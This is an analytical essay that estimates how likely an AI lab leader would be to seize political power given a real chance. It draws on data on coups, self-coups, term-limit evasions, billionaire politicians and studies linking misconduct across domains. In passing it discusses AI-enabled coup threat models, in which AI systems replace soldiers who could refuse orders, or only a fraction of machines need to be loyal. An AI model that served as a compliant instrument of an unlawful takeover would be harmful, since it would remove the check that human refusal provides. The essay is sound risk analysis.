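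Newer work shows that leaders still evade term limits, but it provides fewer usable rates. According to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024), the leaders of 14 African countries have evaded term limits and stayed for more than two terms. African leaders increasingly respected term limits between 2000 and 2015, but the trend then reversed. Freedom House (2026) describes a variation in which leaders remove age limits. In October 2025, lawmakers in Djibouti abolished the maximum age for presidential candidates so that Ismail Omar Guelleh, in office since 1999, could run for a sixth term.

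*Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup, 2023) covers a longer period and more ways of expanding power. It lists 495 takeovers by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019, an average of almost two per leader. This suggests that leaders who remove one check on their power often remove another. The list includes only leaders who carried out a takeover, so it doesn't show what share of all leaders did so.

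### Coups and self-coups

Coup researchers have many more events to study than term-limit researchers do, but nobody has counted the people who could have staged a coup and did not. The standard source, *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to remove the sitting executive. It counts an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. It lists 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227, just under half, succeeded.

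The number of coup attempts depends on how they are defined. Powell and Thyne started from 14 earlier lists and rejected about 800 of the events on them. In 171 cases they found no evidence that anything had happened, and 167 more involved no open attempt, often only a plot or a rumour. Governments have a motive to invent plots, since a plot gives them an excuse for repression. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* includes conspiracies and lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026. Without the 281 conspiracies, 472 of the remaining 880, or 54%, succeeded.

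Powell and Thyne count an event as a coup only if the perpetrators come from inside the state, so private people appear in their data only as supporters of someone else's coup, as companies sometimes have been. This rule excludes attacks by mercenaries, and it would also exclude a company head who took over a government with the company's own AI systems. Business leaders are therefore absent from the standard list of coup-makers partly because its rules exclude them.

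Coups are still happening. Africa Defense Forum reported that soldiers overthrew the governments of Guinea-Bissau and Madagascar in late 2025, while an attempt in Benin failed after regional forces intervened. On their data page, Powell and Thyne have tentatively added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* reports 491 attempts since 1950 in more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year). That is about 4% per country per year, but the attempts are heavily concentrated in some places.

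Europe had only 12 of Powell and Thyne's 457 attempts, or 2.6%, and four of the 12 succeeded. Europe is an imperfect stand-in for rich democracies, because for much of the period it also contained communist states and right-wing dictatorships. *Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) separates coups that replace a whole regime from those that change only the person at the top, and finds that poverty predicts only the first kind. A lab leader who took over a democracy would be replacing the regime, so on this evidence the wealth of the United States is some protection.

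Self-coups are a closer match for the presidents above. John Chin and Joe Wright, in an article that Asia Times republished in December 2024, counted 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups, and a third of the attempts were in the last ten years. More than half targeted the courts or the legislature, and around 40% were meant to undermine an election or keep its winner out of office. The count excludes changes to term limits that followed constitutional procedure, such as the one that let Evo Morales of Bolivia run again, so it would include relatively few of the presidents in the study by Versteeg and colleagues.

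In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) found 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, and another 90 incidents that met only some of the criteria. The total is higher at least partly because Goldsmith counts unelected leaders too. He also notes that scholars disagree about what a self-coup is, and even about when and where self-coups have happened.

Neither count comes with the number of leaders who made no attempt. If about 1,500 people have led democracies since 1945, which is only a guess, the 46 attempts equal roughly 3% of that number. The 3% covers clearly illegal acts, unlike the 26% for term limits, but most of those 1,500 leaders never had to choose between leaving office and breaking the law.

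Chin and Wright say self-coups typically do not happen in long-established democracies, because citizens and institutions there have developed democratic habits. Their list nevertheless includes Donald Trump's pressure on state officials and his vice president to overturn the 2020 election. Trump maintains that the election was stolen and denies wrongdoing. The list also includes South Korea, a rich country that had been a democracy for more than three decades when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Yoon defended this as a lawful use of his powers. All 190 members who reached the chamber voted to end martial law, including 18 from his own party, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. The German research institute GIGA (2025) calls the episode a self-coup and concludes that partisan networks in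 the security services can endanger even a democracy with strong institutions.

Both attempts failed, so wealth and democratic experience may do more to defeat self-coups than to prevent leaders from trying. Two cases are too few to be confident of that.

### Why expected success affects who tries

Self-coups have a high success rate partly because, as Chin and Wright point out, a leader who expected to fail would probably not attempt one. The best-known account of how such expectations form is in *Seizing Power*, a book on military coups by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, explains Singh's argument in the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

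On this account, a coup is a problem of coordination. Most soldiers don't want to kill their fellow soldiers, and they want to be on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Before a coup, everyone expects the army to obey the government, so an officer who rebels can expect arrest, even if most of his colleagues dislike the government too. Plotters have to convince the army that the coup has already succeeded, so they seize radio stations and announce that the senior generals support them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, it becomes more believable, and soldiers who might have resisted decide that it is too late.

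Sometimes the plotters call the senior officers to a meeting and tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup. An officer who objects has to do so in front of people who may all be part of it. Davidson argues that a small minority, perhaps a tenth of the army, can win this way against a majority that prefers the old government but doesn't know it is a majority.

The same person may therefore do nothing in one situation and stage a coup in another. Suppose success would be worth G to someone, and failure would cost L, each compared with doing nothing. If the chance of success is p, trying is worthwhile when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means when

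p > L / (G + L)

If a failed coup would be four times as bad for someone as a successful one would be good, perhaps because failure means prison or death, they would attempt it only if the chance of success were above 80%. If that chance rose from 30% to 90%, the share of people with these preferences who would attempt a coup would rise from none to all, without any change in their character.

This picture is simplified, since people misjudge their chances and some would refuse on moral grounds whatever the odds. Ordinary coups fail half the time, so many plotters either accept poor odds, overestimate them, or have reason to fear what will happen to them if they do nothing. But *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a thesis that models coup attempts and their outcomes together, found that the expected chance of success significantly affects whether anyone tries. Military regimes were especially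 vulnerable to coups.

The low rates in strong democracies are therefore hard to interpret. Presidents there may be less willing to break the law, or just as willing but aware that they would fail. If they hold back because they expect soldiers to refuse, that restraint would disappear once machines replaced the soldiers, as Forethought's report argues. Davidson adds that the plotter might need only a tenth of the machines to be loyal, if the rest had instructions to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

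A lab leader in 2026 would put his chance of taking over the United States close to zero. By the formula above, he would not try even if he wanted power very much, so his present restraint is little evidence of what he would do if the chance were 90%.

### Leaders who gave up power

George Washington is the usual example of a man who could have ruled and chose not to. In March 1783, unpaid officers at Newburgh, New York, were considering defying Congress, and Washington talked them out of it. That December, with the war against Britain won, he resigned his command. In 1796 he declined to seek a third term as president, although no law then barred one.

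Washington's character surely influenced his decision to give up power, but so did his circumstances. Much of the army had gone home by December 1783, and thirteen states with their own governments and militias would have been hard to rule by force. He also had a large estate to return to, and much of his later fame came from having left. He lost little by leaving, whereas a ruler who expects prison or exile afterward could lose far more.

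Washington and Caesar are both poor evidence of whether leaders can be trusted with power, because each is famous for what he did with it. The 174 terms that ended without a serious attempt to stay in office in the data of Versteeg and colleagues are better evidence, because nobody selected those presidents for their virtue. But at least some of them wanted to stay. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted that he had, and said he took it no further because he knew it would not work.

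*Constitutional Term Limits for African Leaders* (Africa Center for Strategic Studies, 2024) lists the first leader in each country to obey a term limit. The list includes Daniel arap Moi, who left office in 2002 after ruling Kenya for 24 years, and Thabo Mbeki of South Africa, who resigned some months early in 2008 because his party had withdrawn its support. Mauritania's Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz, who first took power in a coup, left in 2019 even though members of his party had petitioned to abolish the limit. Joseph Kabila of the Democratic Republic of the Congo left in January 2019, two years late. NDI's *Holding the Line* attributes his departure to mass demonstrations, opposition in the senate and diplomatic pressure.

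Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil may be a better example of voluntary restraint. He was very popular near the end of his second term, and supporters proposed an amendment to let him run for a third in a row. He rejected it, left office at the end of 2010, and lawfully won the presidency again twelve years later. But he could expect to keep his influence and possibly return to office, which makes leaving easier.

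These leaders were alike less in personality than in their situation, in which staying looked difficult or leaving looked tolerable. The 26% who tried to stay would presumably also have tried if they had been certain of success, and Rawlings and others like him would have joined them. The share of presidents at their term limits who would stay if they were sure of succeeding is therefore higher than 26%, though nobody knows by how much.

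Like George Washington, lab leaders remain rich, prominent and free if they never try to seize power. That could change for a leader who expected the government to take over the company or send him to prison, as Yevgeny Prigozhin's mutiny suggests.

### Billionaires who enter politics

*Billionaire Politicians*, by Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts, tested a version of the idea that business leaders aren't interested in political power. It found that 242 of the 2,072 people on the Forbes list of billionaires, or 11.7%, had sought or held formal political office. The study included elected posts, cabinet positions and ambassadorships, but not advisory roles, and left out 37 people who had been in politics before they became very rich. By comparison, fewer than 4% of Americans who work in professions that produce many politicians and have thought about running for office actually run.

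Billionaires who enter politics usually obtain office. Only eight of the 242 never did, and billionaire candidates won 80% of the direct elections they entered. Three quarters of the positions they sought or held were national.

But the overall rate is a poor guide to American lab leaders. Nearly half of the 242 were Chinese, and most of those served in legislative bodies with little real power. Outside mainland China, the rate is about 7%. The rate is about 29% in autocracies, 5% in democracies, and 3.7% (21 of 569) in the United States. The American figure predates Donald Trump's second administration. Good Authority reported that Trump chose several billionaires for senior posts and named Musk joint head of the new Department of Government Efficiency.

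Krcmaric and colleagues suggest that billionaires in autocracies often enter politics to protect their fortunes or show loyalty to the ruler. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, once the richest man in Russia, fell out with Vladimir Putin's government and spent ten years in prison, during which he lost most of his wealth. Someone who takes a parliamentary seat to avoid the same treatment is submitting to the ruler, which is almost the opposite of trying to replace him. In democracies, billionaires can usually get what they want by funding candidates or owning newspapers, without running for office.

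Running for office is little evidence that a billionaire would seize power unlawfully, even if they plainly want to govern. Candidates accept that voters may reject them and that the law will limit their powers if they win. Leaders who first gained power through democratic elections made 46 of the 60 attempts to evade term limits, but this doesn't show that such leaders are especially likely to try to stay. The figure counts only those who tried, and many presidents who left on time had also won democratic elections.

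If would-be usurpers among American billionaires were three times as likely as the others to seek lawful office, seeking office would triple the odds that a billionaire was one of them. The probability would still be very small if the prior was small. Not seeking office would reduce the odds by only about 8%, because close to nine in ten would-be usurpers would never have run either. The factor of three is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. It could be below one, since someone planning to take power unlawfully might avoid the scrutiny of a campaign.

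The billionaires who became president or prime minister are more informative, because the office gave most of them a chance to extend their power. Krcmaric and colleagues name eight, including Silvio Berlusconi in Italy, Sebastián Piñera in Chile and Trump. Berlusconi left office in 2006 after losing an election and in 2011 after losing his majority in parliament, and Piñera handed power to an opponent at the end of both his terms. At least one of the eight, Trump, appears on Chin and Wright's list of attempted self-coups. Eight cases are too few to estimate how often such leaders try to keep power unlawfully, especially when the classification of Trump's case is disputed.

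### How well these rulers match lab leaders

Of the groups compared so far, presidents at a term limit best meet the test of opportunity, because each held a state's highest office and had to decide whether to leave it. Lab leaders have not faced a comparable choice, and if they ever do, it may not come on a date that everyone knows in advance.

Lab leaders are a poor match for this class in how they were selected. Presidents have spent years seeking political office, building parties and attracting followers, and coup leaders have usually made their careers in an army. Lab leaders chose to build or manage companies. Some may also want political power, but the path to their jobs doesn't select for that desire as an election campaign does. This is a reason to expect that a smaller share of lab leaders than of presidents would be willing to take or keep power unlawfully.

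A president who wants to stay in power already commands the army, appoints officials and often has a majority in parliament, whereas a lab leader would have to overcome all of these from outside. The thesis *Leadership Transitions and Survival* found that leaders who overstay tend to remain in power longer than leaders installed by coups, which suggests that keeping power is easier than taking it. But presidents depend on crowds staying at home and soldiers following orders, and most failed attempts ended because people refused to cooperate. If advanced AI removed the need for their cooperation, a lab leader could face weaker constraints than any president in the data.

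The most serious problem with the 26% is that it consists mostly of constitutional amendments, which many people regard as abuses but which are not clearly illegal. A lab leader doesn't run a government, so he has no term of office to extend by amendment. He would have to take a post lawfully first or break the law more openly than most of these presidents did. Some people who would stay in office with a friendly court's permission would refuse to break the law that openly. The rate for clearly illegal attempts is lower, perhaps a few per cent of elected leaders, but those leaders include many who never had a good chance of success.

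## Whether breaking rules for gain predicts seizing power

The base rates so far describe groups, so a forecaster still has to adjust them for what a particular person has done. Critics of company heads most often cite rule-breaking for commercial gain. They argue that someone who misled investors or ignored a regulator would also disregard a constitution. Their argument implies that commercial rule-breaking has a likelihood ratio well above 1 for seizing power.

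### What each kind of rule-breaking is for

An executive who hides losses usually wants to keep what he already has. Nick Leeson, the trader whose losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, said he first used his secret account to cover a colleague's small mistake. He later hid far larger losses of his own. Like the other frauds described earlier, this kind of concealment depends on the existing legal order, so the offender tries to avoid the rules and has nothing to gain from abolishing them.

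Companies that break rules to win a market often do so openly because they want the rules changed, although Uber used its Greyball software to evade regulators. Founders who compete by breaking rules object to particular rules, and usually accept that a court or legislature will make the final decision.

Someone who seizes power takes away everyone else's ability to overrule him. He may prepare as secretly as a fraudster, but according to Naunihal Singh's account of coups, the final act has to be public. He also wants obedience from people who have no lawful way to remove him, whereas a fraudster wants money or time and a regulatory entrepreneur wants customers.

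These differences suggest the link is weak, but a single trait could still lie behind all three kinds of conduct. Davidson, Dey and Smith (2012), in *Executives' "Off-The-Job" Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*, draw on criminologists who explain crime by low self-control and disregard for social norms and laws. Disregard for the law could plausibly extend to politics. Low self-control seems less relevant, because a company head who wanted to take over a state might have to prepare secretly for years. A belief that one's own judgment should override the rules would be a better candidate, but researchers have not measured how strongly it connects commercial and political offences.

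Whatever a person's character, misconduct could also lead him to seize power to avoid punishment. Julius Caesar broke the law as consul in 59 BC, and his enemies threatened to prosecute him once he gave up his command. Ancient writers counted fear of a trial among his reasons for marching on Rome ten years later, though some modern historians doubt that he was in much danger of being tried. A company head who expected to go to prison for fraud might reason the same way.

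The formula from the previous section shows how large this effect could be. In that example, success was a gain of 1, failure was a loss of 4, and the threshold for trying was an 80% chance of success. Now suppose that doing nothing would mean a loss of 3, because it would end in a conviction. Compared with doing nothing, success is now a gain of 4 and failure a loss of only 1, so the threshold falls to 20%. On this reasoning, an offence that could still send someone to prison is more worrying than an equally serious one that he has already settled.

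### Whether misconduct carries over between areas of life

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren tests in which they could cheat, lie or steal. *Against Moral Character Evaluations* (Vranas 2009) reports an average correlation of about 0.26 between scores on the different honesty tests, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the scores followed a bell curve, a child who was more dishonest than average on one test had about a 58% chance of being more dishonest than average on another, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

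*Lack of Character* (Doris 2002) uses findings from social psychology to argue that behaviour depends on circumstances much more than the traditional idea of character allows. Vranas goes further and argues that we are almost never justified in judging a person good or bad overall. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, most people obeyed instructions to give a screaming stranger what they thought were powerful electric shocks. In other experiments, most people risked electrocution to help someone who seemed to have been electrocuted. Vranas concludes that most people would behave terribly in many situations and admirably in many others, and that seeing someone act badly in two situations should hardly change our forecast of how they will act in a different one.

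Vranas accepts that people behave consistently when the same situation recurs, which is why we can usually predict what our friends will do. Those predictions often fail in unfamiliar situations. A real chance to take over a state would be unfamiliar to almost anyone, especially someone who has only worked in business.

The psychologist Seymour Epstein objected that correlating single acts is like judging intelligence from single test questions. One act is a noisy measure, and averaging many acts should remove much of the noise. If every pair of acts has a correlation of r, the correlation between two averages of K acts each is

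Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r)

If single tests correlate at 0.26, as Hartshorne and May found, the average of nine tests would correlate at 0.76 with the average of another nine. This seems to favour judging lab leaders by their records, since they have made hundreds of known business decisions.

But the formula assumes that all the situations are equally closely related. In a hypothetical example from Vranas, acts of honesty correlate at 0.3 within school and within parties, but at only 0.1 between the two settings. The correlation between a child's average honesty at school and at parties then can't exceed one third, however many acts we average. Predicting a single act is also harder than predicting an average. Even if Epstein's assumptions hold, the correlation between a very long record and one further act can't exceed the square root of r, which is 0.51 for the children's tests. Both limits apply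 to a forecast about a lab leader, because it uses many acts in business to predict one act in politics.

Hartshorne and May's later work gives Vranas some support. With a colleague, they combined 23 tests of honesty into one score and made similar scores for cooperation, inhibition and persistence. The correlations between these scores ranged from 0.049 to 0.361, which is evidence against the idea that someone who behaves badly in one respect will generally behave badly in others. The correlations don't refute Epstein's claim that honesty itself is consistent, because they compare different virtues.

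A weak correlation can still matter for rare behaviour. Suppose the tendency to break commercial rules and the willingness to seize power both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.26, and the most willing 2% of people would try to seize power if they had the chance. Among the 10% of people most prone to breaking commercial rules, about 5% would then try. If the correlation were only 0.1, about 3% would. Either increase is large relative to 2%, although at least 95% of this group would still not try. Nobody has measured the correlation, so both values are assumptions.

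Studies of working adults are less artificial than tests on schoolchildren. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) followed about 1.2 million financial advisers registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015. In an average year, 0.6% received a new misconduct disclosure, such as a regulatory penalty or a settlement with a customer. Advisers with an earlier offence were about five times as likely to offend as the average adviser, even when the researchers compared advisers at the same firm, in the same county and year. If misconduct were random, about 2% of offenders would have had a second disclosure, but 27% did.

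The probability of another disclosure was 11% one year after an offence, about 4% after five years and 1.5% after nine, so an old offence deserves less weight than a recent one. Egan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the early repeats may be further disclosures about the same affair. Good Authority's *this is how unethical financial advisers can get away with it* adds that these advisers may be innately dishonest, or may have little reason to behave well once they have lost their reputation. Either way, they repeated an offence in the same kind of job, where even Vranas would expect consistency.

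Davidson and colleagues looked for a link between private conduct and corporate fraud. They used background checks on the chief executives of 109 companies that the US securities regulator had pursued for accounting fraud, and of 109 similar companies that it had not. At the fraud companies, 20% of chief executives had a legal record, compared with 4.5% at the others. The offences included speeding, drunk driving, drug crimes and domestic violence. Twelve chief executives at the fraud companies had committed serious offences, compared with none at the others.

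The researchers also examined companies that had made honest accounting errors, to check whether the records merely reflected careless management. At these companies, 8% of chief executives had legal records, close to the 7% in a comparison group. The researchers then compared the chief executive with the chief financial officer at 75 of the fraud companies. The regulator was again more likely to have named an executive as a perpetrator if that executive had a record. Because both executives worked at the same firm, differences between companies are less likely to explain the result.

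However, the percentages correspond to only about 22 chief executives with a record at the fraud companies and five at the others, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 11. The sample also contains only frauds that the regulator detected. Dey (2022), one of the three researchers, describes later work that found similar links with insider trading, but that work comes from the same research programme, so it is not an independent replication.

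Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019), in *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings*, used data that hackers stole in 2015 from Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs. They matched the names and billing addresses of paying customers to police officers, financial advisers, people the securities regulator had sued, and executives of listed companies. Among 960 Chicago police officers with a record of complaints, 2.9% had paid to use the site, compared with 1.3% of similar officers without such a record. Among financial advisers, the figures were 3.3% for those with recent misconduct and 1.4% for the rest.

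Companies whose chief executive or chief financial officer had used the site were about twice as likely in a given year to face a shareholder lawsuit or to have misstated their accounts. Use by other senior executives made no difference, which suggests the result reflects the people in charge more than a general company culture. Griffin and colleagues see their findings as evidence against the view that ethics depends mainly on the situation. Similar results in four settings make it somewhat more likely that the link is real, though all four come from one team using one leaked database. Only about 28 of the police officers with complaints, and about 12 of the others, had paid to use the site.

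The result on police officers comes closest to political conduct, because officers exercise the state's authority over citizens. Officers with the most serious complaints against them, which included excessive force, bribery and official corruption, were especially likely to use the site. But an officer who takes a bribe is abusing power that the state gave him and can take back, which is a much smaller step than breaking the state's control over him.

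These studies compare offenders with similar people who did not offend, so dividing one percentage by the other gives a likelihood ratio. The figures for repeat offending are rougher and rest on the assumption that 7.3% of advisers have a record, as Egan and colleagues found.

| Evidence about the person | Offence in question | Ratio if the evidence is present | Ratio if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
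| Earlier misconduct as a financial adviser | New misconduct as a financial adviser | About 5 | About 0.7 |
| Chief executive's legal record | Accounting fraud at the company | 4.4 | 0.84 |
| Paid use of an infidelity website | Misconduct as a financial adviser | 2.4 | 0.98 |
| Paid use of an infidelity website | Misconduct as a police officer | 2.2 | 0.98 |

The highest ratio is for people who repeated an offence in the same job, and the lowest ratios are for private betrayals that break no law. The ratio is probably lower when the two kinds of conduct are less alike, although drunk driving and accounting fraud are not very alike. Seizing power differs from commercial misconduct in its purpose, risks and scale, so a ratio as high as 5 would be surprising. None of the studies includes anyone who tried to take over a government.

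### Larger stakes and more power

A lab leader's past temptations may also have been too small to reveal what he would do for control of a state. Most experiments on honesty involve even smaller temptations. In the most common design, people roll a die or toss a coin in private, report the result, and earn more money for some results than others. Researchers can't identify individual liars, but they can compare the group's reports with what chance would produce.

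*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of the money they could have gained by lying. The maximum gain ranged from a few cents to $50, and the amount hardly affected how much people lied.

These results can't be used to predict what people would do for much larger sums, such as a billion dollars. On the scale that Abeler and colleagues use, 0 means that a group claims as much as honest people would and 1 means that everyone claims the maximum. The average was 0.234. Each extra dollar lowered this figure by 0.005 in comparisons between studies and raised it by 0.003 in comparisons between groups within the same study. Both slopes are close to zero over the range tested, but extending the first in a straight line would imply that lying disappears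 after an increase of about $50, while extending the second would imply that it becomes universal after about $260.

The chance of being exposed seems to affect lying more than the amount of money at stake. In new experiments, Abeler and colleagues found that people lied less when the researchers could see the true result, and more when the best result was common, which made claiming it less suspicious. Agne Kajackaite and Uri Gneezy tested larger payments in 2017 with a game in which people chose a number in their heads, rolled a die and reported whether the two matched. Nobody could discover a lie in this version, and people lied more when it paid more. A lab leader who controlled the systems that record his actions might be in a similar position, so his honesty under scrutiny is limited evidence of how honest he would be without it.

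Field experiments with lost wallets also suggest that more money doesn't necessarily make people more dishonest. Alain Cohn and colleagues had research assistants hand in more than 17,000 wallets at hotels, banks, museums and other public places in 40 countries, saying they had found them on the street. Staff tried to contact the owner of 40% of the wallets that held no money and 51% of those that held about $13. In the three countries where the researchers also tried about $94, the rate rose to 72%. *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs to consider local norms* reports that Cohn and colleagues attributed the pattern to concern for the owner and reluctance to feel like a thief.

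A 2023 replication in China found that counting emails to the owner understated people's honesty, because many who had not sent one had kept the wallet safe. The self-image explanation also suggests a limit to the comparison with political power, since a person who takes over a government can tell himself that he is rescuing the country, while a receptionist who keeps $94 has no flattering way to describe the act.

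Other experiments varied how much power people had. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and colleagues put participants in charge of small groups and let them divide money between themselves and their followers. Some options gave the leader more but reduced the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders took these options more often when they had more followers and when they had more choices. In the second, with 240 participants, people who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but power still made their behavior worse over time.

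Other research supports the first part of that result. *Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 16 studies to measure the link between cheating and honesty-humility, a personality trait that earlier research had associated with less cheating. If power weakens that link, even an accurate report that a lab leader used to be honest would become less useful as he gained power.

Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2012. They surveyed 173 working adults and ran an experiment with 102 students, who first wrote about either a time when they had held power or an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a shared pool to improve their own chance of winning a $100 prize, but if the students took too much, nobody could win. Those who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points regardless of their moral identity,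 meaning how much being a moral person mattered to their self-image. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5.

The two studies differ in ways that might explain the disagreement. Bendahan and colleagues gave people actual control over other people's payments and observed them over repeated decisions, whereas DeCelles and colleagues only reminded students of what power felt like and recorded one decision. Psychologists have had trouble replicating many experiments that rely on such reminders. The experiment by Bendahan and colleagues is therefore probably the better guide, although the game allowed leaders to take more than their share, so those who did broke no rule. Neither experiment gave anyone power they could keep, and the participants had not spent years working to get it.

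Together, these experiments give little reason to think that most people become ruthless as soon as the reward grows, though they give some reason to worry about power that nobody else can observe or check. But control of a state is so much bigger a prize than $100 that the experiments can't show whether the people who behaved worst in the laboratory would also be the ones to try to seize power.

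### Companies that backed overthrows

Commercial motives have led a few businesspeople to help overthrow governments by force. In January 1893, a committee made up mostly of lawyers and businessmen deposed Queen Liliʻuokalani of Hawaii after she tried to introduce a constitution that would have restored royal powers. The American minister landed more than 160 sailors and marines from a warship, and the queen gave way under protest to what she called the superior force of the United States. Sanford Dole, a judge from a missionary family, became head of the new government.

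Sugar was part of the motive. An American tariff law of 1890 had ended Hawaiian sugar's advantage in the American market, and annexation would have made Hawaiian growers domestic producers. But Hawaii's richest sugar magnate, Claus Spreckels, opposed annexation, partly because American law threatened the plantations' supply of contract labour. People with similar commercial interests took opposite sides, so those interests alone don't explain who joined.

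Political conduct would have been a better warning than any commercial offence. In 1887 several of the same men, including the lawyer Lorrin Thurston, had used an armed militia to force King Kalākaua to accept a constitution that stripped him of most of his power. This resembles the repeated takeovers that Baturo and Tolstrup found among heads of state.

Samuel Zemurray, an American banana trader in Honduras, is a closer match for a company head acting on his own behalf. In 1910 the US government was arranging a loan under which American bankers would have supervised Honduran customs, and Zemurray feared losing his tax concessions. He helped Manuel Bonilla, a former president, buy a ship and weapons and return with mercenaries. Bonilla was president again by early 1912, and Zemurray received generous concessions. Zemurray wanted a friendly government but apparently did not want to run it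 himself, so he is an accomplice under the definition used here.

In 1970, Salvador Allende, a socialist who had promised to nationalise major industries, was close to winning Chile's presidency. The telephone company ITT owned most of the Chilean telephone company, and its chief executive, Harold Geneen, offered the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) up to $1 million to help stop Allende. The agency refused the money but advised ITT on how to pass at least $350,000 to Allende's conservative opponent. An ITT executive later told a Senate committee that the $1 million was for projects such as housing, but John McCone, an ITT director who had once run the CIA, testified that it was meant to support a coalition against Allende.

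Allende took office anyway. The Chilean armed forces overthrew him in September 1973, and investigators have not shown that ITT took part. ITT's 1970 offer shows that a large listed company was willing to interfere with the choice of a foreign president to protect an investment. It also shows how little the company could do alone, since it had to ask a government agency to act.

In all three countries, the businesspeople were responding to a threat to their property or privileges. They also needed someone else's force: an American warship, a former president with armed supporters, or an intelligence agency. If advanced AI gave a company its own force, as Forethought fears, someone with Zemurray's motive would no longer need an ally like Bonilla.

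These cases do not show how often companies support coups, because historians remember them for what the companies did. Governments nationalised hundreds of foreign-owned businesses in the 1960s and 1970s, and only a few of the owners are known to have supported a coup. Others may have done so secretly. ITT's role, for example, became public only after a journalist obtained its internal papers. The companies also targeted small or foreign states, where they had less to lose than if they had attacked the government that protected their headquarters.

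### How far the estimate should move

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 2% prior that a lab leader would try to seize power given a real chance, and then learns that the leader has broken commercial rules. With a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds rise from 2:98 to 4:98, which is a probability of about 3.9%. A ratio of 5, the figure for repeat offending by financial advisers, would raise the probability from 2% to about 9.3%.

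The ratio is limited by how common rule-breaking is among founders who would not seize power. If q is the share of them who have broken commercial rules, the ratio can't exceed 1/q, because at most 100% of those who would seize power can have done so. If q is 50%, the maximum is 2. If q is 80%, the maximum is 1.25, and the 2% prior can rise to at most about 2.5%. The actual ratio would normally be lower. If 60% of founders who would seize power have broken rules, and 50% of the rest have, it is 1.2.

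If the prior came from founders, a leader's rule-breaking must be compared with that of other founders. Ignoring a licensing rule might look alarming by the standards of the general public but quite ordinary among people who built companies like Uber. The base rate assigned to founders already accounts for some of their rule-breaking.

Describing the conduct more precisely can raise the ceiling on the ratio. Disobeying a court order or deceiving the directors who are supposed to supervise the company is presumably much rarer than breaking a regulation, and is closer to escaping legal checks. If only 5% of founders who would not seize power had done such a thing, the ratio could be as high as 20. The actual ratio may be lower, though, and a critic who searches a leader's career for the rarest-sounding offence will always find something. It is safer to decide which kinds of conduct count before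 examining any particular leader.

For ordinary commercial rule-breaking by a founder, a ratio between 1 and 2.5 seems defensible. The upper end is close to what Griffin and colleagues found for infidelity and professional misconduct, and to what a correlation of 0.26 would produce in the example above. The lower end applies if the two kinds of conduct are unrelated. With a 2% prior, this range gives a posterior of 2% to 4.9%. The ratio could even be below 1 for a founder who broke a rule openly, argued for changing it and obeyed when a court ruled against him, since he has shown he will accept a decision he dislikes.

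A clean record is usually weaker evidence than an offence, as the last column of the earlier table shows. One reason is that many people with clean records were never tempted. Suppose that 30% of executives ever face a serious temptation to break the rules, and that 80% of would-be usurpers and 40% of the others give in to it. A clean record then has a likelihood ratio of 76/88, or 0.86, which lowers a 2% prior only to 1.7%. If we know that an executive was tempted and resisted, the ratio is 20/60, and the probability falls to about 0.7%. A known case in which a leader could have gained by breaking a rule and chose not to is therefore stronger evidence than years without a known temptation, unless he held back only because he expected to get caught.

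Several offences are stronger evidence than one only to the extent that they are independent. Three independent offences with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would multiply the odds by 8 and raise a 2% prior to about 14%. But if a start-up breaks the same licensing rule in three cities, its founder has probably made one decision and carried it out three times, so the combined ratio stays close to 2 and the estimate close to 3.9%. Offences against different people, in different jobs and under different pressures are more likely to be independent.

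## What the AI leaders have said and done

People who fear a particular lab leader usually point to things he has said or done, and so do his defenders. This evidence belongs in the estimate, but should move it far from the base rate only if a *power-seeker*, meaning someone who would seize political power given a real chance, would probably have acted differently from anyone else in the leader's position. Most public statements fail this test because a power-seeker could easily make them too. Commitments are better evidence if they take away something a power-seeker would need and the leader can't easily reverse them. The best evidence is usually what a leader does when a rule or a board stands in the way of something he wants.

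### Statements about concentrated power

In April 2016 Musk wrote, in reply to a question from the New York Times, that he and others had created OpenAI because no one company or person should control AI. By September 2017 he was asking to control OpenAI. Altman told Bloomberg in June 2023 that nobody should trust any one person with this technology, and that it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him. The board fired him that November, and he returned within five days. Both men may have meant what they said at the time, but their statements were poor predictors of what happened later.

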